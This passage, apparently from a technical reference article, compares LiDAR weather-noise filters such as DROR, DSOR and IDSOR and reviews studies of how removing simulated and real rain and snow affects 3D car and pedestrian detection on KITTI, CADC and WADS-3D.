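| DROR | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1,700 |
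| DSOR | 0.83 | 0.93 | 2,500 |
| DDIOR | 0.47 | 0.97 | 14,200 |
| IDSOR | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1,200 |

The fifth filter, a version of IDSOR that estimates f(r) from the scan itself, scored 0.92 on both measures. The test data had 170,882 points, about as many as one or two full scans. Yan and Bengtsson ran DDIOR with its published settings but tuned the other filters. At a railway crossing with simulated rain, DSOR deleted the signal towers completely and DROR deleted parts of them, while IDSOR kept most of the towers and rails. That rain came from the same simulator as the curve in IDSOR, which gave IDSOR an advantage.

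Precision and recall are also poor guides to detection performance, which Yan and Bengtsson did not test. Deleting 1,200 points would hardly matter if they all came from the nearest building, but it could remove dozens of distant cars from the scan.

### What filtering does to detection

Li and colleagues applied a neighbour filter to their corrupted KITTI scans. The filter compares each point with its 50 nearest neighbours and removes outliers beyond three standard deviations. With the filter, the mean loss on cars rose from 11.0 to 13.6 points. Combining it with part-aware augmentation gave a loss of 13.4 points.

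The filter did harm even when the corruption added no points. For cars rotated by a few degrees, it raised the loss from 0.5 to 3.2. The size of the neighbourhood probably explains much of this. Beyond about 50 m, the rear of a car has fewer than 50 points (calculated for this reference), so some of the "neighbours" must lie on other surfaces, and the car's own points look isolated. The detectors had also been trained on unfiltered scans, which did not contain cars thinned out by the filter.

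Filtering reduced the loss in car detection for only one of the 25 corruptions, scattered background points, where the loss shrank by 0.9 points. The loss grew by 2.1 points in simulated snow and by 5.6 in simulated rain. Pedestrian detection improved by only 0.1 points, or 1.2 with part-aware augmentation.

Results in real snow are similar. In Hahner and colleagues' test, DROR lowered AP for all seven detectors in heavy snowfall, which they attribute to its removal of valid points. AP fell by an average of 3.5 points in clear weather, 2.6 in light snowfall and 0.9 in heavy snowfall (calculated for this reference). In heavy snowfall, DROR raised AP by 0.6 points for cars within 30 m, where most of the snow points are, but lowered it by 2.1 for cars between 30 and 50 m (calculated for this reference). Removing snow therefore helps more as snowfall gets heavier, but it still harms the detection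 of distant cars.

If that trend continued, filtering would help in still heavier snow. This is consistent with Yang and Bos's finding that filtering raised AP by 6.7 points on average on WADS-3D. Their two-stage filter probably also removed fewer points from real objects, because it takes intensity into account. A bright point on a distant car is more likely to be kept than with a filter that uses only neighbouring points.

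On CADC, the same filter made almost no difference. Yang and Bos relate this result to a 2022 argument by Vattem, Sebastian and Lukic that filters are obsolete because detectors can learn to tell weather from objects. Yang and Bos suggest that the argument holds in moderate snow, but that explicit filtering is essential for high-resolution sensors in extreme snowfall.

The two datasets differ less in snowfall than this explanation implies. Snow made up an average of 9.0% of the points in WADS-3D and 6.7% in CADC. The training differed more, because only the CADC detectors were trained further on scans from the dataset they were tested on. The filter had removed snow from those scans, but it probably missed some flakes, and the detectors could also learn the sensor's characteristics and the local streets. Familiarity with the sensor may therefore have given the CADC detectors the benefit that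 the WADS-3D detectors got from the filter. Repeating the filter test after giving the WADS-3D detectors the same further training would show how much of the 6.7 points is due to the density of the snow.
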